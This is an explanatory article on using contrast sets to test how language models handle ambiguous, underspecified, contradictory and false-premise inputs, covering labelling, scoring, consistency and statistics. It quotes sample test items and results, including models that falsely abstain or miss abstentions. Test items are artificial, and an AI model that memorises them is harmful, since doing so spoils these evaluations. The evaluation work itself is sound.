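# Using contrast sets to test how language models handle ambiguous and conflicting inputs

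## What contrast sets are, and what makes an input ambiguous or conflicting

A contrast set is a group of test inputs made by changing one original input slightly, usually in a way that changes the correct response. Researchers use contrast sets to test whether a language model responds to the content of an input or to some accidental feature of it. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method under this name, for tasks in which every altered input had a definite correct label. Others have since applied it to inputs without one, such as questions with two readings, tasks with a missing detail, and passages that contradict themselves. The right response may then be to ask a clarifying question, decline to pick an answer, or point out the problem.

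### One passage in six versions

In the passage "Maria met Elena at the harbour on Tuesday. Maria had missed the ferry.", the answer to the question "Who missed the ferry?" is Maria. Gardner and colleagues call a starting input like this the pivot. A perturbation is a deliberate, describable change to the pivot. In the table below, the question and the first sentence stay the same, and only the rest of the passage changes.

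| Version | Rest of the passage | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot | Maria had missed the ferry. | Maria |
| Clear | Elena had missed the ferry. | Elena |
| Ambiguous | She had missed the ferry. | Ask who "she" is, or give both readings |
| Underspecified | One of them had missed the ferry. | Say that the passage does not settle which |
| Contradictory | Maria had missed the ferry. Both women had caught it. | Report that the two sentences conflict |
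| False premise | Both women had caught the ferry. | Say that neither of them missed it |

The clear version is like the inputs in the original contrast sets, where changing one name changes the answer. The ambiguous version has two reasonable readings, each with a complete answer. "One of them had missed the ferry" has a single reading, but it is underspecified, meaning that it lacks information needed to determine the correct response.

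An input is conflicting when its parts cannot all be true, as in the contradictory version, or cannot all be obeyed, as when a user asks for a one-word answer with a full explanation. A question has a false premise when it assumes something untrue. "Who missed the ferry?" assumes that somebody did, and the passage in the last version contains enough information for the model to correct the person asking. The question conflicts with the passage in that version, whereas the passage in the contradictory version conflicts with itself, whatever the question.

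### Why a high test score can mislead

Developers usually collect one pool of examples, split it at random, train a model on the larger part and test it on the rest. Any accidental pattern in how people wrote the examples then appears in both parts. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) documented such patterns in a task where a model reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis follows from it (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

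Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI to fit given labels. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the contradiction is that she is not taking money for her sticks, and the neutral hypothesis is that she is selling them to help provide for her family. The first uses a negation and the second adds a purpose, and habits like these leave patterns in the data. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI's entailment examples, although they have no particular bearing on entailment. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it predicted the labels well.

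The fault persists in newer data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same kind of cue in examples written by language models. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model scored 51% on MMMU Pro, a ten-choice test of questions about images, without seeing the images or the questions. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a model that saw only the answer choices scored 83% on the two-choice test TruthfulQA-v2. These scores prove that a shortcut exists but, as *Answer Matching* cautions, not that a model uses it when given the whole question.

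### The local decision boundary

Collecting more data in the same way would not help, since the new examples would carry the same biases. Gardner and colleagues illustrate their remedy by picturing each input as a point on a plane, with a winding border separating the points with one correct label from those with another. If the collected examples miss the places where the border winds, a straight line divides them well enough, and a model that has learned that line scores highly. Researchers cannot fill in all the gaps, but they can pick one test input and sample the points close around it, where the straight line and the true border may differ.

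More formally, they treat a decision boundary as the assignment of a correct label y to every input x. The local decision boundary around a pivot x is the set

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

that is, every input x′ whose distance d from the pivot is less than some small number ε, together with its correct label y′. A contrast set is any sample from this set, typically one in which y′ differs from y. A model's contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it gets every member right.

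The definition does not specify how to measure the distance between two sentences or how to draw the sample. Gardner and colleagues left both to expert judgement. A person who knows the dataset well writes an input that is similar to the pivot but differs from it in a way that matters. They found automatic rewriting suitable only for the easier cases, because a rule that changes an input's correct label mostly requires a model that can already do the task. They also preferred the people who built the dataset to crowd workers, because the builders best understand what it is meant to test. For most of their ten datasets, an edit took between one and three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand edits.

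The edits have to be small so that the edited input keeps most of the pivot's accidental features. A model that relies on those features will then repeat its old answer, which is now wrong. In one film review, the writer "felt quite sick by the end", and the edit changes "sick" to "happy". In a news sentence about an astronaut's career, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events.

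The writers also avoided using models while writing the edits. If a writer sees a model's answers while editing, the edits start to target that model's peculiarities, even unintentionally, and the finished test reflects one model's failures instead of the task. Gardner and colleagues thought it acceptable to try a model on a few early edits to learn which phenomena were worth the time, provided this stayed separate from the actual writing.

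### What the first contrast sets found

The 2020 scores come from models far weaker than present ones, but they show what the method can detect. Each model was at or near the best then available for its dataset. The table covers six of the ten datasets and includes human scores for the four on which the researchers also tested people. Scores are percentages correct, except for Quoref and DROP, which use F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer.

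| Dataset | Model, original test | Model, contrast set | Model, consistency | People, original test | People, contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (opinion of film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who a pronoun refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (applying a stated cause to a new case) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
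| NLVR2 (is a sentence true of two photographs) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | – | – |
| DROP (arithmetic and ordering in a passage) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |

The human scores are meant to rule out the possibility that the edited inputs were simply harder or noisier than the originals. They do so convincingly on IMDb, where the model lost 9.6 points and people lost 0.4. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so some of the edited passages probably were harder. Gardner and colleagues describe human performance as comparable throughout, which is a generous reading of the Quoref result. They took the tests themselves, on examples written by other members of the team.

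Their most telling example is about grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A parser (a program that works out sentence structure) got both sentences right in 17.3% of such pairs, although each sentence offered only two reasonable choices. The same type of parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark. In effect, the parser favored one word over the other almost regardless of what followed "with".

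Gardner and colleagues also recommended recording what each edit changed, so that errors could be counted by type. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 where an edit had added a reasoning step and 47.3 where it had reordered events. Such a diagnostic profile can reveal a weakness that is not visible in the overall score. A model that fails on a contrast set has the decision boundary wrong near that pivot, but a model that passes may still have faults that the sampled points did not expose.

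*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) examined whether larger models had closed the gap. The study tested Flan-T5-11B on the nine text-only contrast sets from 2020, using an instruction and eight worked examples. The model's training had already included the training data of those nine datasets. Consistency rose a good deal on ROPES, Quoref, IMDb and MC-TACO (a test of common sense about time), but stayed low on every dataset except IMDb. On DROP and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model beat the 2020 scores on the ordinary test without becoming more consistent. Prompting it to reason step by step did not raise consistency on any dataset. Two newer models, Llama-2 and Tülu-2, were on average less consistent than Flan-T5.

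Current models do far better, though a similar gap persists. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains families of four closely related questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model was right on every variant in every repeated run, the average dropped to 85.8%. The lower figure reflects both sensitivity to the variant and variation from run to run. The team also built its families from questions that at least one of five models had already failed, a practice that Gardner and colleagues advised against.

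### Tests that keep the answer fixed

Contrast sets are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which also involve small changes to inputs. To make an adversarial example, an attacker searches for an edit that changes a particular model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. The edits in a contrast set change the correct answer, and they are chosen without regard to how any model responds.

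In practice, attacks do not always preserve the correct label. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to check five automatic attack methods on natural language inference and found that for three of them, about 40% of the edits had changed the correct label. The estimated error in GPT-4's judgements was 10% to 20%. A human reader who reviewed edits by one method, TextFooler, rejected 35% as invalid. Some of these were incomprehensible, and others left two labels about equally plausible. The attackers had accidentally produced ambiguous inputs and scored models as wrong on them.

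Paraphrase tests change only the wording, so "Who failed to catch the ferry?" should still get the answer Maria. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, describes a strict version in which the information sought, the supporting evidence, the names, the numbers and the expected outcome all stay fixed. A variant is included only after checks confirm that the request is unchanged. Models often fail paraphrase tests. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), only a minority of models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a question.

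A paraphrase test penalises a model for changing its answer when the meaning stays the same, while a contrast set penalises it for keeping its answer when the correct one changes, so neither test catches the other's target error. A model that replied "Maria" to everything would pass any paraphrase test on the ferry passage and fail the contrast set. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests for both errors with families of five logic questions, in which most rewordings preserve the answer and one reverses it. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right but got every question right in only 60.3% of the families; o4-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, scored 98.6% and 96.9%. GPT-5.4-mini did fairly well on the reversals (94.6%) and worst on contrapositives, where "if it rains, the ground is wet" becomes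 "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining" and the answer should stay the same.

### What ambiguity and conflict add

Gardner and colleagues held that a contrast set should test the original task more thoroughly without introducing a new challenge. Ambiguous and conflicting inputs break this rule. When a film review is changed from hostile to friendly, the new label is still one of the task's original labels. But when a passage says "She had missed the ferry" and doesn't make clear who "she" is, no name in the passage is a safe answer. In the notation above, y′ must now range over responses that the original task never offered, and several of them may be acceptable at once. A model that writes free text can give such responses, unlike a sentiment classifier from 2020 that could output only "positive" or "negative".

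The simplest extension adds one option to the list. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a model edits a multiple-choice question just enough to make every listed answer wrong and adds "None of the above", which becomes the correct choice. Free-text replies have to be sorted into categories. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines research agents, which are programs that search for material and write long reports. It sorts their replies to underspecified requests into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and carry on, and those that show no sign of noticing that details are missing. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, use direct answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a reply that states an assumption, such as "Assuming you mean Maria, yes", has no category of its own. They find that models overwhelmingly answer directly, even though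 the same models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it.

Abstention means declining to give a single answer because the input does not support one. Under the judging instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), a single answer with no disclaimer of ambiguity counts as a failure to abstain, even if it is accurate. For conflicting inputs and false premises, a bare refusal is a poor response because it does not tell the person what is wrong. A good reply identifies the two sentences that conflict or corrects the premise.

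Researchers disagree on where ambiguity ends and underspecification begins. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a method for removing information from agents' tasks, draw the line as the ferry table does. They call a request ambiguous if it has several valid interpretations, each leading to a complete answer, and underspecified if it can't be solved without the missing information. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, make a similar distinction for single words. "Bat" has two separate meanings, whereas "animal" has one general meaning that covers dogs and much else. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) instead lists ambiguous words and references as one type of underspecification, so "She had missed the ferry" would count as underspecified.

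How an input was made does not determine its type either. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to make an ambiguous question, which is to remove the phrase that limits it to a single answer, such as a year or a place, and change as little else as possible. A question about who won a tournament, with the year deleted, is ambiguous under the definition in Pu and colleagues, even though deleting the year looks like withholding information, because the question has a complete answer for every year in which the tournament took place. The term "false premise" is used just as loosely. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (2025) uses it as a heading for both bad wording and incomplete or contradictory conditions.

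*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) defines ambiguity by counting the preferences a user would have to add, which avoids the dispute. Let q be the question and P = {p₁, …, pₙ} a set of the user's preferences. Together, q and P must leave exactly one answer, and removing any member of P must bring the ambiguity back. The size of P is the number of points at which a model faces more than one plausible interpretation. For "She had missed the ferry", P has one member, which settles whether "she" means Maria or Elena. If the question also left unclear which of two ferries was meant, P would have two members. The definition suits requests to an assistant, where the user knows what they want. It is less useful for contradictions, because no user preference can make both sentences true.

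The longer list of responses allows two opposite errors. Replying "Maria" to "She had missed the ferry" is a missed abstention, and asking who is meant when the passage names Maria is a false abstention. Gu and Chen found many false abstentions. On 250 questions about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 replied "Cannot be determined" five times in its ordinary setting and 119 times with its reasoning effort set to high. All of those replies were wrong, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 52.4%. A test with only flawed inputs would have scored such replies as correct, which is the main reason for keeping the pivot and the clear version in the set.

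Flawed inputs can also carry artifacts. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) examines what shortcuts a fact-checking model can learn from the way researchers construct examples labelled "not enough information". A contrast set gives some protection against such shortcuts because its flawed and sound members share nearly all their words. But if every ambiguous version replaces a name with a pronoun, a model can still score well by abstaining whenever the input contains a pronoun.

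Even a real flaw does not always call for abstention. *RefusalBench* (2025) grades its perturbations by strength, and requires a correct answer when a contradiction is mild but a refusal when it is stronger. If the ferry passage also included a passer-by who thought Elena looked as if she had missed a boat, the answer would still be Maria.

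## How altered inputs are labelled, scored and checked

Most benchmark items have an answer that few people would dispute. Ambiguous items are harder to label because they are meant to be open to dispute. Before scoring a model on "She had missed the ferry", for example, someone has to decide that the sentence has no single answer.

### Who decides that an input has no single answer

Gardner and colleagues had the expert who wrote each edit label the result. This works well when the edit replaces "Maria" with "Elena", but less well when it is meant to create ambiguity, because a writer who has just replaced a name with a pronoun has both possible referents in mind. A fresh reader may take "she" to be Maria, the subject of the previous sentence, and never notice another reading. The expert can show that a second reading exists, but is a poor judge of whether ordinary readers would find it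 reasonable.

One way to detect ambiguity is to have several people label the same text and see whether they disagree, although disagreement can have other causes. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, defend treating disagreement as a sign of ambiguity in natural language inference. Given "John likes Mary", most people would say that "John doesn't know Mary" contradicts it, but someone who imagines Mary as a celebrity John admires from afar could reasonably call it neutral. People may also disagree because the guidelines don't say whether two sentences refer to the same person, or because an annotator chooses "entailment" merely because the sentences share many words. Jayaweera and Dorr note that there is no established method for separating these causes. Annotators can also choose the same label while reading the text differently, so agreement does not prove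 that a text is clear.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn disagreement into a number. They work with rules and policies, and ask each rater whether a policy permits a given case and whether it prohibits it. Averaging the two replies gives a judgement x between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (permitted), with 0.5 for a rater who cannot tell. If x̄ is the mean over ℓ raters and s² the variance between them, the disagreement is

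d = 4x̄(1 − x̄) = (4/ℓ) Σ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s²

The sum measures how unsure individual raters are, and 4s² measures how far they differ from one another. Suppose ten people judge whether "she" is Maria. If five firmly say yes and five firmly say no, d is 1 and all of it comes from 4s². If none of the ten can tell, d is also 1, but all of it comes from the sum. The label "ambiguous" alone does not distinguish the two groups. A clarifying question would seem natural to the unsure raters, but the confident ones might wonder why the model was asking. The score also depends on which raters and cases the researchers choose, so it can rank texts only when both stay the same.

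Models cost less than human raters, and many studies rely on them. Dong and colleagues tested the shortcut of asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy is. This method failed on policies written to sound decisive while leaving their application open, or the reverse. Simulated raters who judged particular cases did recover the intended distinction, but the comparison with real human disagreement covers only one policy domain.

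Models also differ in what they know. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) separates how many correct answers a question has from how many a particular model can produce, and finds that larger models produce more of them. A model that has heard of only one of two people with the same name will treat a question about that name as clear. Disagreement between models is not a reliable sign of ambiguity either. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examines whether models can tell which conditions an automatic checker of agents' work could verify. The models gave decisive and opposite answers, whereas real ambiguity should have made them uncertain in similar ways. The same model also reversed its answer when the wording changed but the meaning did not.

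Some studies of agents determine whether a detail is necessary by removing it from a task and observing whether agents still succeed, instead of relying on opinions. The label then depends on the agents used. A capable agent may guess the missing detail from context, which makes the detail look unnecessary, and a weak agent may fail for an unrelated reason.

In a few subjects, researchers can calculate the label. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some problems specified a load or speed beyond the point of collapse, so part of the requested answer had no valid value. Two independent solvers computed each limit c, which was compared with the stated load or speed d to give the margin m = d/c − 1. A positive margin means the design is impossible.

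Even these labels depend on how one reads the text. Where two beam sections met at a support, both solvers used the strength of the weaker one, as standard theory requires, but the problems did not state this. If the strength of the stronger section is used instead, 14 of the 20 impossible beams in the main set become possible. Beam violations of 3% or less can also disappear if the printed numbers are rounded values. Yang and Wang therefore report separately on the six beams that are impossible under either reading. Studies of ambiguous language could likewise report separately on their least disputable items.

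### Accuracy and consistency

In some pairs, the model should answer a clear version and abstain on an ambiguous one. The table shows three ways of responding to these pairs that ignore the difference between the two versions. It assumes that every answer the model gives to a clear version is right.

| Policy | Clear versions right | Ambiguous versions right | Accuracy | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
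| Always answer | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always abstain | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Accuracy is the same in every row. Pair consistency distinguishes the two fixed habits from coin-tossing, but a coin-tosser would still score 25% on such pairs, so a model with that score is doing no better than chance. In sets of four where each member requires the same two-way choice, a coin-tosser would get 6.25% of sets entirely right.

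With larger sets, models with the same accuracy can have very different consistency. If a model makes 40 errors on 100 sets of four items (400 items in total), its accuracy is 90%. Its consistency is 60% if the errors fall in 40 different sets, and 90% if they fill ten sets completely. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the expected consistency is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%.

Comparing the observed figure with the one expected if errors were independent helps to locate a fault. A result near 60% could mean that the model handles three versions perfectly and misses 40% of the ambiguous ones. A result near 90% means that the model gets every version of a few pivots wrong, which suggests a problem with their subject matter and not with ambiguity. In the tests by Gardner and colleagues, the parser mentioned earlier scored 64.7% on the original sentences and 46.0% on the edited ones.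 If its errors had been independent, it would have got both sentences right in 29.8% of pairs. The actual figure was 17.3%, as one would expect from a parser that favours one attachment and so gets one sentence right and the other wrong.

Consistency also falls as sets grow. If a model is 90% accurate and its errors are independent, its consistency is 81% for pairs and 53% for sets of six. Consistency scores from datasets with different set sizes therefore can't be compared without an adjustment.

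The current measure of this gap is *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues used to test 18 models on 544 prompts in 136 families. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on whole families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. To pass a family, a model must give 16 correct replies, one for each of four variants in each of four runs. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would pass only 61% of families. The observed scores are much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. All five models reached 100% on a companion measure that allows four attempts, which suggests unreliability more than missing ability.

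*Humanity's First Exam* mostly tests things other than ambiguity. False-premise questions were one of the team's five starting areas, alongside logic, vision, arithmetic and following constraints, and visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Its 86% figure measures general reliability on easy questions, and a model could do better or worse on ambiguous ones. The figure may also soon be out of date, as Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by frontier models over the previous six months.

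Set scoring also magnifies labelling errors. If 2% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 98% on single items but only 92% on sets of four. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* reports that label errors are pervasive in existing benchmarks and hide models' remaining failures. It proposes smaller benchmarks, curated to remove both wrong labels and ambiguity. Builders of deliberately ambiguous test sets need to check just as carefully that the intended ambiguity is present.

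### False and missed abstentions

A model that abstains too often can have the same accuracy as one that abstains too rarely. Results for three of the models Yang and Wang tested show how much a combined figure can leave out. The table combines results for beams and disks and scores only the decision to accept or reject a design, not the calculated values.

| Model | Impossible designs rejected | Possible designs wrongly flagged | Correct decisions |
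|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 29 of 38 | 18 of 38 | 49 of 76 (64%) |
| Opus 5 | 10 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 48 of 76 (63%) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 38 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 76 of 76 (100%) |

GPT-6-Luna and Opus 5 have almost the same total but make opposite errors. Their totals would differ sharply outside the test, where probably far fewer than half of requests are flawed. If one design in 20 were impossible and both error rates stayed the same, GPT-6-Luna would decide wrongly about 46% of the time and Opus 5 about 4% of the time. Opus 5 might still be the more dangerous choice, because accepting a beam that will collapse does more harm than querying a sound one. Readers need both error rates to judge this.

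The scorer also needs a rule for replies that fit neither category. Gemini 4 Argon rejected three of the 20 impossible beams, accepted two and returned nothing for the other 15, mostly because it ran out of time. Yang and Wang count an empty reply as a miss, so the model scored 3 out of 20. It would have scored 18 if they had counted empty replies as refusals. Replies that contradict themselves need a rule too. Three models accepted impossible designs in 74 replies. In 27 of these, the status field read "solved" even though the text stated the violation or gave a limit below the stated load or speed. Yang and Wang scored these as failures because engineering software would act on the status field. A study of whether models detect violations might reasonably score them differently.

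For free-text replies, researchers often use another model as the judge. In *AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, two people each judged 100 replies to ambiguous questions and agreed on 97% of them. The model judge agreed with one of the two on 91%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge gives each verdict. Kappa was 0.93 between the two people and 0.80 between the person and the model. A kappa of 0.80 is adequate for comparing average scores but less so for measuring set consistency. If a judge wrongly failed 9% of good replies, with independent errors, a perfect model would pass only 69% of sets of four.

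A judge also needs testing on whether it recognises false abstentions, which are replies that abstain without cause. For a second dataset, *AmbiSteer* drew half of the unambiguous examples from a model that the researchers had pushed towards listing several answers, so the sample included such replies.

### Comparing two results on the same items

When a developer changes a prompt and reruns the same test, the useful evidence comes from the items whose result changed. McNemar's test uses only those items. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items. The old and new methods were both right on seven and both wrong on four. The new method was right on eight items that the old one got wrong, and wrong on one that the old one got right, a net gain of 35 percentage points.

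If the methods were equally good, each of the nine changed items would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and the chance of eight or more fixes would be 10/512. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.039. An exact test that ignored the pairing and compared 15 right out of 20 with 8 out of 20 would give about 0.054. The exact calculation suits small numbers, and *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results (Chandrahas, 2026), uses it for fewer than 25 changed items. For 25 or more, the library uses an approximation based on (|f − b| − 1)²/(f + b), where f is the number of fixes and b the number of breaks.

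Developers should run McNemar's test separately on flawed and sound items. An instruction to "ask if anything is unclear" might correct 30 missed abstentions and cause 30 false ones. The test would find no difference on the pooled items, even though the model's behaviour had changed on 60 of them. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they are not in a contrast set with many variants per pivot.

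### Why many variants add little information

If a model misunderstands the ferry passage, it will probably get several versions of it wrong. Kim, Gu and colleagues found the same tendency in arithmetic, where capable models failed systematically on some families of grade-school problems that differ only in their details. Ten replies about versions of one passage therefore carry less information than ten replies about different passages.

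Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. For m variants per pivot, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same pivot. It is 0 when the variants behave like unrelated questions and 1 when they all pass or fail together. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. A test with 1,600 items from 100 pivots has 16 variants per pivot. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 4, and the test carries the information of about 400 independent items. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is then 2 percentage points, whereas a calculation that ignored the grouping would give 1.

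The assumed 0.2 is not extreme. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, used results from Anthropic's models to compare standard errors that allow for grouping with naive ones that do not. The ratio of the first to the second was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. This implies a ρ of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, where many questions share a passage, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Researchers often seem to neglect this correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

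The usual solution is to resample whole pivots. A program draws 100 pivots at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the variants of each one drawn, and recomputes the score. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on which pivots the researchers chose. Both Chandrahas and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resample this way.

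It is better still to plan for the problem by using more pivots. With ρ at 0.2, 100 pivots can't provide more information than 500 independent items, however many variants are added. Spreading the same 1,600 items over 400 pivots, with four variants each, would provide as much information as 1,000 independent items. Set consistency is counted per pivot, so with 100 sets and a consistency of 66%, the margin of error is about nine points either way, regardless of the number of variants in each set.

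The correlation does help when researchers measure how much worse a model does on ambiguous versions than on clear versions of the same pivots, because the difficulty that both versions share cancels out. The variance of a difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), so a positive covariance makes the estimate more precise. Miller recommends paired comparisons between models for the same reason. A contrast set is therefore more efficient for measuring the effect of a particular edit than for estimating a model's overall accuracy.

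### Checking that a set tests what it claims to

If a model gets the pivot wrong, its failure on the altered version is not evidence about how it handles ambiguity. Researchers can score altered versions only where the model answered the pivot correctly, ideally in several runs so that a lucky guess does not qualify. Models may then be scored on different items, so the results should include the number of pivots each model passed. Yang and Wang also tested the underlying skill by asking for the collapse limit in separate questions. No model's median error exceeded 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% violation. Opus 5 nevertheless accepted 19 of the 20 impossible beams. On new designs, when asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, it rejected every impossible one and flagged no sound ones. Poor arithmetic cannot explain these results, and the form of the request evidently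 affects whether the model rejects impossible designs.

The edit should also be the only difference between the versions. Adding a contradictory sentence makes a passage longer, and a model might react to the length. A control edit of the same size that leaves the answer alone, such as "Both women had brought umbrellas", tests for this. When Yang and Wang gave models a sheet stating the physical limit, they gave the comparison group a neutral note with a matched word count. Their possible and impossible designs, which they call twins, are less tightly controlled. The numbers in each were drawn independently, so the designs can be compared as groups but not pair by pair.

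People who did not write the edits and do not know the intended labels need to read both versions. They should disagree or hesitate over the altered version but not over the pivot. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a collection of altered medical cases, tests for such a shift by recording whether all annotators agreed on each case before and after the change, then applying McNemar's test to the cases where consensus appeared or vanished. The same procedure would show whether deleting a name makes a set of passages ambiguous to readers.

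A simple cue should not be enough to pick out the altered items. Yang and Wang tried to predict which designs were impossible from the stated load or speed alone. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen impossible design ranks above a randomly chosen possible one, where 0.5 is chance. On an earlier set of theirs, the AUC was between 0.94 and 1.00, so a model could have done very well by rejecting large numbers without calculating anything. On the new set, it was between 0.48 and 0.57. Classifiers that used all the stated inputs found no consistent cue either, although the small sample limits what they could have detected. For text, the equivalent check is to train a simple classifier on features such as length, pronouns and negations.

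### Why failure is stronger evidence than success

When a set passes these checks, a repeated failure is a counterexample to the claim that the model handles that kind of input. But a model may succeed without handling that kind of input, by following a cue that nobody tested for, guessing, or learning to handle the sampled edits but not the ones next to them. Gardner and colleagues claim only "negative predictive power" for contrast sets, since annotators cannot label every input near a pivot.

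Adding more sets reduces the role of luck, but slowly. A model that would fail 3% of all such sets still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent ones without a mistake. Even a much larger run without mistakes would support conclusions only about the kinds of pivot and edit in the sample. A failure is evidence against the model only if the label is correct, and the label may be wrong if most readers, like the model, read "she" as Maria.

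## Test sets written by people: ambiguous sentences, questions and contexts

A writer who labels "She had missed the ferry" as ambiguous can support the label by writing two clarified versions, one saying that Maria missed the ferry and the other that Elena did. Other people can then check whether each version is a fair reading of the original. In most of the test sets below, the ambiguous input is the pivot and its clarified versions make up the rest of the contrast set.

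### Sentences with two readings

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 English examples in the format of natural language inference. An example counts as ambiguous only if different readings lead to different labels, and 35.2% of the examples qualify. For instance, "John and Anna are married" can mean that they are married to each other or that each of them has a spouse. The two readings lead to different labels if the hypothesis is that they are not a couple, but to the same label if the hypothesis is that John has a spouse.

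In another example, the premise is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and the hypothesis is that the cat was not hit. The speaker may be voicing a worry, which leaves the hypothesis open, or breaking bad news, which contradicts it. The correct response gives both labels and a rewrite of the premise for each, beginning "I'm worried" for neutral and "I'm sorry to share that" for contradiction. When nine crowd workers each had to choose one label for the original, seven chose neutral and two chose contradiction. All nine chose neutral for the first rewrite and contradiction for the second.

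Agreement between workers also rose across the ambiguous examples, from 0.12 on the originals to 0.67 on the rewrites, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters. The workers accepted 96.7% of the true readings as possible, against 46.7% of decoys, which were paraphrases made by translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. Ambiguity explains most of the disagreement here, because the disagreement largely disappears once a rewrite leaves only one reading. Jayaweera and Dorr pointed out that disagreement can also have other causes.

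The labels still depend on trained intuition. When four of the researchers separately reviewed the same 50 examples, their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 on whether "entailment" belonged in the label set, 0.62 for "contradiction" and only 0.44 for "neutral".

Liu and colleagues then gave six models the ambiguous examples and asked them to write out the readings, with a label for each. Crowd workers judged 50 replies per model, without knowing that a model had written them. They accepted 32% of GPT-4's replies, 18% of ChatGPT's and 10% or fewer of the others'. The comparable figure for the dataset's own rewrites was 89.7%. Linguistics students wrote most of those rewrites and the researchers corrected them before the crowd saw any, so this is not quite a human score on the same task. The margin of error on GPT-4's score is about 13 points, far too small to explain the gap between it and the figure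 for the rewrites.

Even 32% may be generous. Given "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT repeated the sentence twice, adding once that he therefore does follow his dreams and once that he does not. Each addition forces one reading, so workers could accept replies of this kind, but neither identifies the ambiguous phrase. (His mother may have advised him to follow his dreams, or he may ignore her in order to follow them.)

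A second test used true-or-false statements about what a sentence may mean, need not mean, cannot mean and can only mean. GPT-4 scored 63.0%, where guessing would give 50%. It got all four statements right for only 2.5% of readings, less than the 6.25% expected from guessing, so its errors were systematic. For 76% of the pairs of readings, GPT-4 agreed that the sentence might mean either one, but also that the sentence could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second.

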